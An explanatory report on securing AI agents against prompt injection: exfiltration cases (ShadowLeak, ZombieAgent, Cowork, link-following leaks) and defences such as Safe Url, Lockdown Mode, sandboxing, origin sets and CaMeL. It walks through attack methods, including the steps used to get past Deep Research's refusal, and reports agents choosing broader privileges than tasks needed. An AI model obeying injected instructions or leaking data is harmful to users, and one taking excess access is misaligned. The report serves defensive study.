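Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, as if asking a colleague for a favour. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection, since the employee supplied the prompt, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch. Anthropic concluded that only limits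 on network access and on which files Claude could read would have prevented the theft.

### How a web address carries data out

An agent hijacked by prompt injection can leak stolen text by requesting a web address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address that ends with "data=" followed by something private. Even previewing a link can send such a request, often without the user noticing.

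Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested link previews at eBay. Their agent automatically fetched the title and description of any page the user mentioned, and the researchers hid instructions in that text. Although the user asked only for a summary, the attack sent out secrets in about 89 percent of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks. Splitting a secret across several requests also got it past simple filters that look for sensitive data.

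Extra instructions to the model helped little in these tests, but restricting which domains the agent could contact worked considerably better. The researchers used one small model and put the secrets directly in its context, so the 89 percent figure is weak evidence about current products. The comparison between defences is more useful because a domain list works the same way with any model. The effect of an instruction can also depend heavily on its wording. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), telling a model to keep a secret confidential "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9 percent to zero, but the rate was 48.8 percent with a version that named specific behaviours and left out that phrase.

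### The 2025 attack on ChatGPT's email access

Radware's *ShadowLeak* reproduces the restructuring email that OpenAI says worked in 50 percent of tests, and explains how the security company's researchers developed it. They targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report, while it had access to a Gmail account. The email called the attacker's server a "compliance validation system", and the agent was supposed to add the employee's name and home address to the server's URL.

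The first versions of the attack failed because the agent refused plain requests to send personal data. The researchers then found that the agent had a tool for opening web pages, and telling it to use that tool by name worked some of the time. Blaming failures on the internet connection and asking the agent to retry worked more often, but the agent still sometimes left out the personal details. Finally, they told the agent to convert the details into Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, as a security measure. Radware thinks this worked because OpenAI's later checks received only a harmless-looking string.

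Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. Neither company explains why OpenAI's figure is half as high, but Radware had several variants of the email, so the two companies may have tested different ones. Both rates are high for an attack that only needs the victim to make an ordinary request.

The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's network monitoring could not detect or block them. EchoLeak, by contrast, moved data out through content that Copilot displayed to the user. Radware reported the OpenAI flaw on 18 June 2025 and says the company had fixed it by early August.

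A later attack, ZombieAgent, got around the fix by leaking data one letter at a time. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that OpenAI had not stopped the agent from adding a single letter to a web address. OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had put them in the chat.

### How Safe Url works

OpenAI's general defence against such leaks is called Safe Url. In most attacks that OpenAI knows of, the model refuses to send the data, and Safe Url is for the cases where it doesn't. It covers page visits in the Atlas browser, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research. For web addresses, the check works roughly as follows:

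1. The agent is about to open a page or load an image.
2. Software looks for the exact address in an index of public pages. OpenAI's crawler builds this index without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
3. If the address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's private data.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another way or shows the user the address and warns that it may include information from the conversation.

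Encoding the data does not defeat this check. Radware's Base64 string hid the employee's details, but an address ending in that string would not have been in a public index.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but thought it would be inadequate. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could route data through one of them. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which OpenAI says can train people to click through warnings without thinking. Safe Url has a milder version of this problem, since new pages and pages with personalised addresses are presumably missing from the index, and few users could tell whether a Base64 string contained their data.

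An attacker can still use public addresses to leak data by assigning a meaning to each one. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a trick that the security blog first published in 2023 and OpenAI's paper also acknowledges. An attacker with 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, can instruct the agent to spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order.

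The blog suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. That would help, but an attacker could use a different set of pages for each position in the secret. A six-digit login code would need 60 pages, ten for each position, and the visits could arrive in any order. Stealing a whole mailbox this way would take a huge number of visits, so Safe Url greatly reduces how much an attacker can take. It offers less protection for short secrets, such as login codes and passwords.

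OpenAI's posts about Safe Url do not include the share of leaks it stops or how often it interrupts users. In *The Framing Gap*, none of 48 valid attacks on the ChatGPT product leaked data, while the model available through OpenAI's API leaked data in up to 100 percent of trials. Safe Url may explain some of that difference, but the test could not establish the cause. Even if the attempts were independent, zero leaks in 48 would be compatible with a true leak rate of about 6 percent. Still, a team that builds on the API should not assume that it gets ChatGPT's protections.

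A company may also fail to apply a good check everywhere. OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, but the blog Embrace The Red found that the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it.

### Rules in Chrome and Claude

Chrome's browser agent has a similar rule. Parker writes that a deterministic check limits model-written addresses to known, public ones. When a page itself sends the browser to a new site, Chrome's critic model decides whether to allow it. An attacker's page could therefore try to redirect the agent, and the critic might allow it.

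In Anthropic's chat app, Claude can fetch only addresses that the user entered or that a web search returned. The original rule also allowed links found on pages Claude had already fetched. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how Ayush Paul exploited this in July. On his website, Paul told Claude that it had to follow links letter by letter to find the user's profile. Each page had a link for every possible next letter, so Paul could read the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links Claude opened.

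Anthropic fixed this by preventing the tool from following links on fetched pages. The drawback is that Claude can no longer read a page of documentation and then open the next chapter unless a search returns that chapter or the user supplies its address.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users who want stronger protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which disables or limits most features that connect to the outside world. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans. The company said in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that the setting was for a small set of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts and self-managed business accounts. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, noted that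 this included free accounts and wrote that the feature "looks really good to me".

The table follows OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be old or missing |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in answers or retrieve them from the web, but users can upload and generate them |
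| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but it can use uploaded ones |
| Code created in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | Administrators choose |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex network access | Unchanged |

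Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An injected model could still write an address containing private data, but the attacker's server would never receive it. Lockdown Mode also turns off Deep Research. This would have stopped Radware's attack, but it also prevents users from running Deep Research on their email for legitimate reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* called the trade-off significant.

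Lockdown Mode does not stop the model from reading injections, so text hidden in an uploaded contract could still make ChatGPT summarise the contract wrongly. Data could also leave through an app that an administrator has enabled. OpenAI advises administrators to enable an app's write actions only if they can confirm that an attacker could not see the result. For example, adding a note to a private company document might be acceptable, but posting a comment that outside contractors can read would not be.

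Personal users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more practical because they get agent mode back without changing their main setting. But they are most likely to turn it off when they need live browsing or connected apps, which is when an injection could do the most damage.

OpenAI's announcement and help page do not include the number of people who use Lockdown Mode. How OpenAI describes the risk of prompt injection may affect how many want to use it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quotes an earlier version of the FAQ, in which OpenAI wrote that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but that its impact could grow. In the current version, OpenAI has removed that reassurance and calls prompt injection a known security risk.

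### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI launched an "Elevated Risk" label together with Lockdown Mode. The label marks certain network features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, usually with an explanation of the danger nearby. For example, a developer who gives Codex network access can read on the settings screen what will change and when such access is appropriate.

According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company's standard warranties also don't cover labelled features, and users should turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risks. A business therefore has reason to check for the label before connecting sensitive data, even if its staff would ignore the warning.

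OpenAI says it will remove a feature's label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It has not named an attack success rate or required an outside test, so customers cannot check whether a feature meets the standard.

### Network limits for coding agents

Coding agents need the network to download packages and read documentation, but the commands they run can send data almost anywhere. OpenAI blocks internet access by default while Codex works in the cloud. Setup scripts still have access, according to OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its guide, so a team can install packages before the agent starts reading untrusted text.

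A developer who turns on internet access can choose the permitted domains individually, start from a preset list of common package sources, or allow every domain. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* also describes how developers can restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the types of HTTP request that mainly retrieve information, and block others such as POST, which programs use to submit data.

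When OpenAI introduced these settings in 2025, Willison highlighted an example where a GitHub issue asks Codex to run a script and report the output. The script uses a POST request to send the latest code change to an outside site. Blocking either the site or POST requests would prevent the leak. But restricting methods offers little protection without a domain list, because a GET request can carry the same data in its URL.

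Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code uses operating system features to confine shell commands. By default, a sandboxed command can read most files on the computer but can write only to the project folder and a temporary one. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each site's name against an allowlist. The list starts empty, so the first attempt to reach a new site triggers a permission prompt, or a classifier check in auto mode. A stricter setting blocks every unlisted site.

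The operating system enforces these limits whatever a command does, so Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking permission. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. With fewer prompts, developers might read each one more carefully. The sandbox is a rare security limit that gives the agent more autonomy. However, the 84 percent figure measures convenience, and Anthropic does not say how many attacks the sandbox has stopped.

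The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, an injected agent could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Under the default settings, the malicious "compatibility check" in the earlier example could still read the developer's cloud credentials, but the proxy would stop it from sending them unless someone approved the new site. A team can also stop it from reading them by listing the credentials file as forbidden.

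#### Gaps and setup work

The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow the ordinary permission rules instead, and many connectors run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The retry normally requires approval, but it runs immediately in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. A developer who relies on the sandbox to make that mode safe therefore has to disable these retries, and also change the default that lets Claude Code run commands without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start.

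Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, which many developers use to run software in containers, does not work inside the sandbox, and most database clients cannot connect from it. The sandbox works on Windows only if the developer installs a Linux environment. A developer can exempt an incompatible tool, but the tool then runs with the developer's full access.

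Codex users have had similar trouble. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer's tests could not reach an outside service, and another user explained that the code had to go through Codex's proxy. Another person's requests failed even after they had turned on access and allowed common package sources. A few complaints do not show how common such problems are, but a developer who spends an afternoon on one may be tempted to allow every domain.

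Stronger isolation can also make an agent harder for companies to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the user's own. Anthropic chose this because most office workers cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. But the virtual machine keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

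### Leaks through permitted destinations

An allowlist blocks an attacker's own server, but many trusted services accept data from anyone. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* collects several demonstrations of this, including one in which researchers bought an expired Salesforce domain. The table lists four more.

| Product | Reported | What the product allowed | How an attacker could collect the data |
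|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity, a coding tool | November 2025 | Visits to a request-logging service on the default allowlist | Anyone can create a page there and read the requests it receives |
| Superhuman, an email app | January 2026 | Images from the Google Docs domain | A Google Form on that domain saved data from the image's address |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Requests to Anthropic's API | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account |
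| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | May 2026 | Emails to the user's own inbox | Images in an email leaked file download links when the user opened it |

In the Cowork case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude used that key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's domain, which Cowork must be able to reach in order to work.

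Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker may be able to use every function at that domain. It fixed Cowork by having a proxy inside the virtual machine accept only requests that carry the session's own token. The proxy rejects requests that use the attacker's key, and Cowork can still reach the API.

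A team can rarely apply such a precise fix to someone else's service. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's may give attackers a way to steal data, since they can have GitHub accounts too. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the site's name and cannot read encrypted traffic, so it cannot tell a download from an upload. Malicious code may also be able to give the proxy the name of an allowed site while connecting to a different one. Companies can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but this requires more setup and gives another program access to their secrets.

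When reviewing an allowlist, a team should ask whether an outsider could receive data at each destination, as well as whether the team trusts the company running it. Many useful services will fail the first test. For coding agents, Willison recommends using only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, to reduce the damage if a key leaks.

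## How can a team narrow what an agent reads and where it can act?

Besides limiting outgoing data, which stops an attack at its last step, a team can narrow the content that enters the model, the sites and accounts the agent can reach, and the credentials it holds. This leaves less to steal and fewer places to do damage. Narrowing one doesn't narrow the others. An agent confined to the company wiki may still have an administrator's login there. Even if its login has few permissions, it may still read pages that anyone can edit.

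### How agents weaken the boundary between websites

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read another origin's data. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (such as https), host name and port number. The policy stops a malicious page in one tab from reading a bank statement in another. But it restricts scripts, so it doesn't stop a browser agent from reading the statement, keeping it in its context and typing it into the malicious page.

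For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI assistants early that year. In their attack, a malicious page displays a sensitive page from another site inside a frame. When the user asks for a summary, an injection tells the agent to include the framed content and enter the summary into a form that automatically submits to the attacker. The whole attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents the access the attack needs, so the model's resistance to injection was the only remaining defence. Many sensitive sites can't be loaded inside a frame, but a malicious advert can also attack the page that contains it.

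Brave, Edge and Firefox did better because they passed their assistants only limited information about a page, which also made the assistants less useful. Kohlbrenner concluded in a University of Washington article that "browser agents aren't ready for the public".

An attacker doesn't need a frame if the agent has already read something private. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, had agents complete a task on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and then visit another site containing an injection. They used imitation sites with invented data. Their results for Atlas, running GPT-5.5, add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. OpenAI's newer models resist injections better, so the rate is probably lower now, but an injection on one site could still expose data the agent read on another.

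### Agent Origin Sets in a shopping task

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) urged developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Google had announced a design of this kind for Chrome a month earlier, called Agent Origin Sets. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping basket on another. If the user were also logged in to their email and bank, the full design would work roughly like this:

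1. The planning model proposes the sites it needs, here a recipe site and a supermarket.
2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. It never receives web content, so text on the recipe page cannot influence it directly.
3. The recipe site goes into a read-only set. The supermarket goes into a read-writable set, where the agent can also click and type.
4. Chrome opens the recipe but withholds frames from unlisted origins, such as adverts. The user can still see the adverts, but the model doesn't receive them.
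5. The agent types the ingredients into the supermarket's search box and fills the basket.
6. If the model wants to open another site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic must approve it first.

Suppose a comment under the recipe tells the agent to copy the user's latest emails into the comment box. The email site is in neither set, so the agent could open it only if the gating function classified it as relevant to buying groceries. The agent also couldn't type the user's delivery address into the comment box, because the recipe site is read-only.

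The design gives much less protection inside a site that the agent is allowed to change. An injection in a supermarket product review could make the agent order the wrong goods. The design also would not stop the inbox attack in webmail, because the agent reads the malicious email and sends the stolen emails on the same origin. In these cases, Chrome would have to rely on its other checks, such as asking the user before it sends a message.

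The sets also have to grow during open-ended tasks. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists searching for deals among the uses of Chrome's agent, and nobody can name every relevant shop in advance. A strict gating function will make the agent miss some deals, while a lenient one may let in an attacker's shop.

#### What Google has released

Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. That version therefore limited where the agent could act, but not what it could read. This fits with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding, about two months later, that Chrome with Gemini still met the conditions for their attack.

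It is unclear whether the read-only set has since shipped. In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that Google was tuning the agent's defences based on real use, but gave no figures. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not distinguish reading from writing.

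Chrome's public source code shows that Google has at least built some of the parts. Chromium (2025) has settings for hiding frames in the agent's screenshots and for checking each move to a new origin. The check on new origins is off by default, but Google can change such settings remotely, so the default doesn't show whether the check is on for users.

### Tracking where data came from

Wang and colleagues built a different protection, SOPGuard, into an open-source browser. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent is about to type data from one origin into another, the browser pauses and asks the user.

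When the agent calculates something from labeled data, such as an average of figures on a bank's page, the result needs the bank's label too. To choose the labels, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier data it used. Labeling everything the agent writes with every site it has visited would be simpler, but a user who had checked their bank balance would then get a warning when the agent filled in an unrelated form. With the two stronger models tested, SOPGuard's labels closely matched those of human annotators, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 for data from up to ten sites.

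SOPGuard reduced leaks in the benchmark to zero. Tasks took 2 to 6 percent longer, with no measurable drop in the success rate. By comparison, none of five tools that scan pages for injections was reliable. One, WebSentinel, missed at most 1 percent of malicious pages but flagged 6 to 44 percent of clean ones, depending on the site.

However, Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a leak if the user approves it. The zero leak count therefore shows that the browser asked in time, but not whether people would refuse. SOPGuard would also ask about harmless transfers, including copying the ingredients to the supermarket's site, which Chrome's design allows without a prompt. Someone who uses an agent mainly to move information between sites would get enough prompts to make approval fatigue likely.

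#### Filtering by author

A company can apply a similar idea to its internal data. Meta, for example, proposes filtering what a coding agent reads based on who wrote it, so the agent could read an engineer's design note but not a customer's bug report.

This suits agents that don't need to read anything from outsiders. It would have been useless for Cline's issue sorter, whose job was to read outsiders' reports.

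Authorship is hard to track because people copy text that others wrote. If an engineer pastes a customer's error log into a ticket, the ticket system records the engineer as the author, but the customer wrote the log. Meta wants the filter to follow the data's lineage (its history across copies), but many workplace tools don't record it. SOPGuard's labels wouldn't solve this, because they cover only what the agent has read and rewritten. Meta gave no results for the filter.

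### Coarser limits on sites and actions

Most products use simpler limits that are easier to understand but fit the task less closely.

| Limit | Example | What an injected agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | Atlas's logged-out mode | Mislead the user, or leak what the user typed |
| Blocked categories | Claude in Chrome cannot open adult or known piracy sites | Act on any site outside the categories |
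| Permission per site | Claude in Chrome's approved plans | Misuse an approved site |
| Administrator's allowlist | Claude in Chrome on Team and Enterprise plans | Misuse any site on the list |
| Control per action | Separate settings for reading and writing in ChatGPT's connected apps | Misuse the permitted actions |

Logged-out browsing protects accounts best because the agent has no access to them. It works well for comparing hotels but not for changing a booking. Claude in Chrome uses the user's existing logins, which is a large part of its appeal. Anthropic's safety guide recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. The user can then log in to only the sites the agent needs, but has to switch between profiles.

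Blocking a whole category of sites also blocks legitimate uses. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from all financial services sites, so people couldn't use it to download a bank statement. Claude now asks for permission before opening these sites, which allows such tasks but makes the protection depend on the user's answer.

Users can also approve sites one task at a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, in manual mode Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use, and it needs further approval to visit others. The list is similar to Chrome's origin sets, but in a form the user can read. The user approves it before Claude opens the pages, so a later injection cannot add a site without triggering another approval request.

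The guide also prohibits some actions in every mode, such as making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails. These bans would limit the harm on an approved site, but the guide doesn't explain how Anthropic enforces them. Software could block some of these actions, such as clicks on a known "delete" button. But the list also includes completing instructions from emails or web content, and enforcing that ban requires a model to recognise prompt injection.

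An administrator's allowlist doesn't depend on each employee's judgement. Anthropic applies the strictest version to organisations that have turned on its HIPAA settings. The extension is off by default for them, and after an owner turns it on, Claude cannot open any site until the owner allows it.

Allowing an entire domain can still be too broad, as the Superhuman attack through a Google Form showed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, forms written by the attacker extracted private data from Atlas in 29 of 30 runs. A company that allowed the whole Google Docs domain to let its agent edit documents would also allow forms like these.

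### Which credentials the agent holds

On an approved site, the agent can do whatever its login permits. Many agents use the user's login, which is easy to set up. Berschadski writes that agents in Chrome's business edition get only data that the employee is authorised to access. Microsoft 365 Copilot had the same limit, but the limit did little against EchoLeak, which used the employee's own access.

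A team can instead give the agent its own account. The account starts with no permissions, so the agent doesn't inherit access left over from the employee's old projects. An administrator can see in the logs which actions the agent took, and can disable its account without locking anyone out. But if many employees share one agent, its account needs enough access to serve all of them, and a junior employee might then use it to read something confidential. To avoid this, the system can allow a request only if the agent and the person asking both have permission, though the team then has to maintain two sets of permissions.

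Tokens that expire quickly limit the damage if one leaks. Cline's exposed publishing token still worked eight days after the flaw became public, whereas a token issued for one release would no longer have worked by then. Short expiry does little when an attacker controls the agent during the task, since the inbox theft takes only two calls. Limiting the token's permissions to what the task needs helps more. If the user asks for a summary, the token could permit reading today's messages but not searching old ones or sending anything.

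Services often don't offer such narrow permissions. Gmail, for example, has a read-only permission for outside apps, but its permission for creating drafts also covers sending. A team that wants an agent to write drafts but not send them has to build its own tool, which keeps the broader token out of the model's reach and offers only a "create draft" function. This takes extra work, but it makes read-only access a practical default because the team can add narrow write functions one at a time.

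An agent can also log in to an account without receiving the password. 1Password's integration for Claude fills in the login directly, so passwords and one-time codes never enter the model's context. Masking a password on screen may not be enough, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some browser agents could read passwords displayed only as dots. An injected agent can't reveal a password it never received, but it can still misuse the account once it is logged in.

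### Do agents choose the weaker tool when it is enough?

Some teams might give an agent both narrow and broad tools and trust it to use the broad ones only when necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this. In one example, a user asks about their calendar, and the agent can use either a calendar reader or a tool that also opens their email and files.

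The researchers wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each had three narrow tools and three broad ones. Two AI judges and human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the job. The tools were simulated, and the narrow ones sometimes returned temporary faults such as connection errors. The agent had up to five turns, and it failed a scenario if it used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

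Six of the 11 models failed more than 30 percent of the scenarios. The worst were small models. Qwen3-8B failed 64.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B failed 55.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed less than 10 percent.

Errors made the better models less careful. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Telling models to prefer minimal access helped, but less so after errors. General safety training was unreliable. It made one Qwen model refuse far more harmful requests, but raised its failure rate in these scenarios from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed specifically at tool choice worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 27 percent with little effect on its general abilities.

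The test is strict, because many engineers would also try something else after two connection errors, and using a broad tool doesn't necessarily cause harm. The test also involved no attacker, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. But similar behaviour occurs in real work. The agent at Anthropic that needed read-only billing access chose a role with full control of the account. Even a failure rate as low as 5 percent wouldn't justify leaving an administrator's tool within reach. It is safer to remove the broad tool or have software require approval for it. Teams that save money by running routine agents on small models have the most reason to do this.

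### The cost of keeping access narrow

Narrow access fails most visibly when a task needs something that nobody put on the allowlist. Berschadski suggests using Chrome's agent to log in to several billing platforms and reconcile invoices. If a new supplier uses a portal that isn't on the list, the agent has to stop until an administrator adds it. That may take a few minutes during the day, but an overnight job could be stuck until morning.

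Someone also has to maintain the lists. Garner Health gave up its hand-maintained command lists, which suggests that the work becomes tiresome. A small company with one agent and ten suppliers can probably manage, but a large one would need to assign someone to do it. Otherwise, managers will approve broad access to avoid the queue of requests.

Permissions also tend to grow, because people notice a missing permission immediately but rarely notice an unnecessary one. In Claude in Chrome, a user can click "Always allow actions on this site" to finish one task, and the permission stays until they revoke it. Anthropic limits the damage by still requiring approval before Claude downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Users can also review their approved sites in the settings, though few are likely to do so without a reminder. A team could make permissions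 expire after a month without use, which would remove most forgotten ones but sometimes interrupt an annual task.

Google and Anthropic have not published figures on how many legitimate tasks these limits block or how much work they take to maintain. A team can measure how many legitimate tasks a new limit would block before enforcing it. Chromium's code includes a trial mode in which the browser checks with Google's server whether the agent may move to a new site, logs the answer and lets the agent continue either way. After a few weeks of such logs, a team would know which tasks a stricter list would have blocked and which permissions nobody had used.

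## Can an agent be designed so that injected text cannot change its plan?

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but the same model still reads untrusted text and chooses the next action. Some researchers separate these jobs by having the agent fix its sequence of actions from the user's request alone, before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Untrusted content can then fill in values, such as a date or an address, but it cannot add a step.

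In the inbox example, the plan would be to list the unread messages, open them, summarise them and show the summary. The attacker's email could spoil the summary, but the plan has no step for sending mail, so the software would never send any.

### Two models with different jobs

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

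Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user. The privileged model handles only the two names. The controller may pass an answer to the privileged model only if software can check it, for example a choice from a fixed list of categories.

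Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. It also does not protect users who paste in an attacker's text themselves, as in Anthropic's exercise with the stolen cloud credentials.

### How CaMeL handles a request

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere found another gap in the dual-model design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through one of their examples. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

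1. The privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and attaches tags recording where they came from and who may read them. The researchers call these tags capabilities.
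3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns the name and the address in a required format.
4. The interpreter tags both values as coming from the notes. Anything the program computes from them inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a small function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their tags. For sending email, the policy might require a recipient the user already trusts. If Bob's address is unknown, the assistant can ask the user.

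Suppose someone with access to the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own and added an instruction to forward the user's mailbox. The instruction has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But the false address still ends up in the program, so in the dual-model design the controller would send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's policy stops the call because the address came from an untrusted file and isn't on the trusted list.

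The attacker still has some influence. They could name a different document, and Bob would receive it unless a policy checked his address against the list of people allowed to read it. If the assistant asks about the unknown address, a hurried user might approve it. The attacker can also change the content of a permitted message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, where text in a calendar entry can change the email's content but not its recipient.

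### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software, with injections planted in the data. The latest version of the CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, reports that the system solved 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. A team with similar results would complete about one-twelfth fewer tasks in return for strong guarantees. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

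Other researchers have had much worse results with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL's released code, but the system completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection came from failing to finish tasks. In 5,581 attack cases, both the attack and the user's task failed, and in 4,706 of these the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping.

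Both papers present competing defences, so their researchers had less reason to tune CaMeL. They also ran it with other models and through adapters. Some failures probably occurred because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these descriptions to every tool to get reasonable results. They consider this a modest, one-time job, but it might be a large one for a company with hundreds of poorly documented internal tools.

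Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested more recent models, in a setup where one agent delegates work to specialised ones. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to write better plans, so the loss may keep shrinking. However, the researchers had turned off the security policies, which would probably have blocked some legitimate actions too.

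CaMeL also offers less benefit to stronger models on the usual tests. Without CaMeL, attacks in a multi-agent variant of AgentDojo succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so a team using GPT-5.5 would have seen no measurable benefit from adding it. The case for CaMeL now depends on attacks outside the benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show that it is immune to stronger, adaptive attacks.

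### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns described in June 2025 by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from universities and companies including IBM and Google. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
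| Action selector | Feeding the results of actions back to the model | Little through outside content, since the model never receives it |
| Plan then execute | Choosing new tool calls after reading tool results | Change what goes into a planned call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | Processing untrusted documents together, or with harmful tools | Get their own document misclassified |
| Dual model | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Change the values that model passes along unseen |
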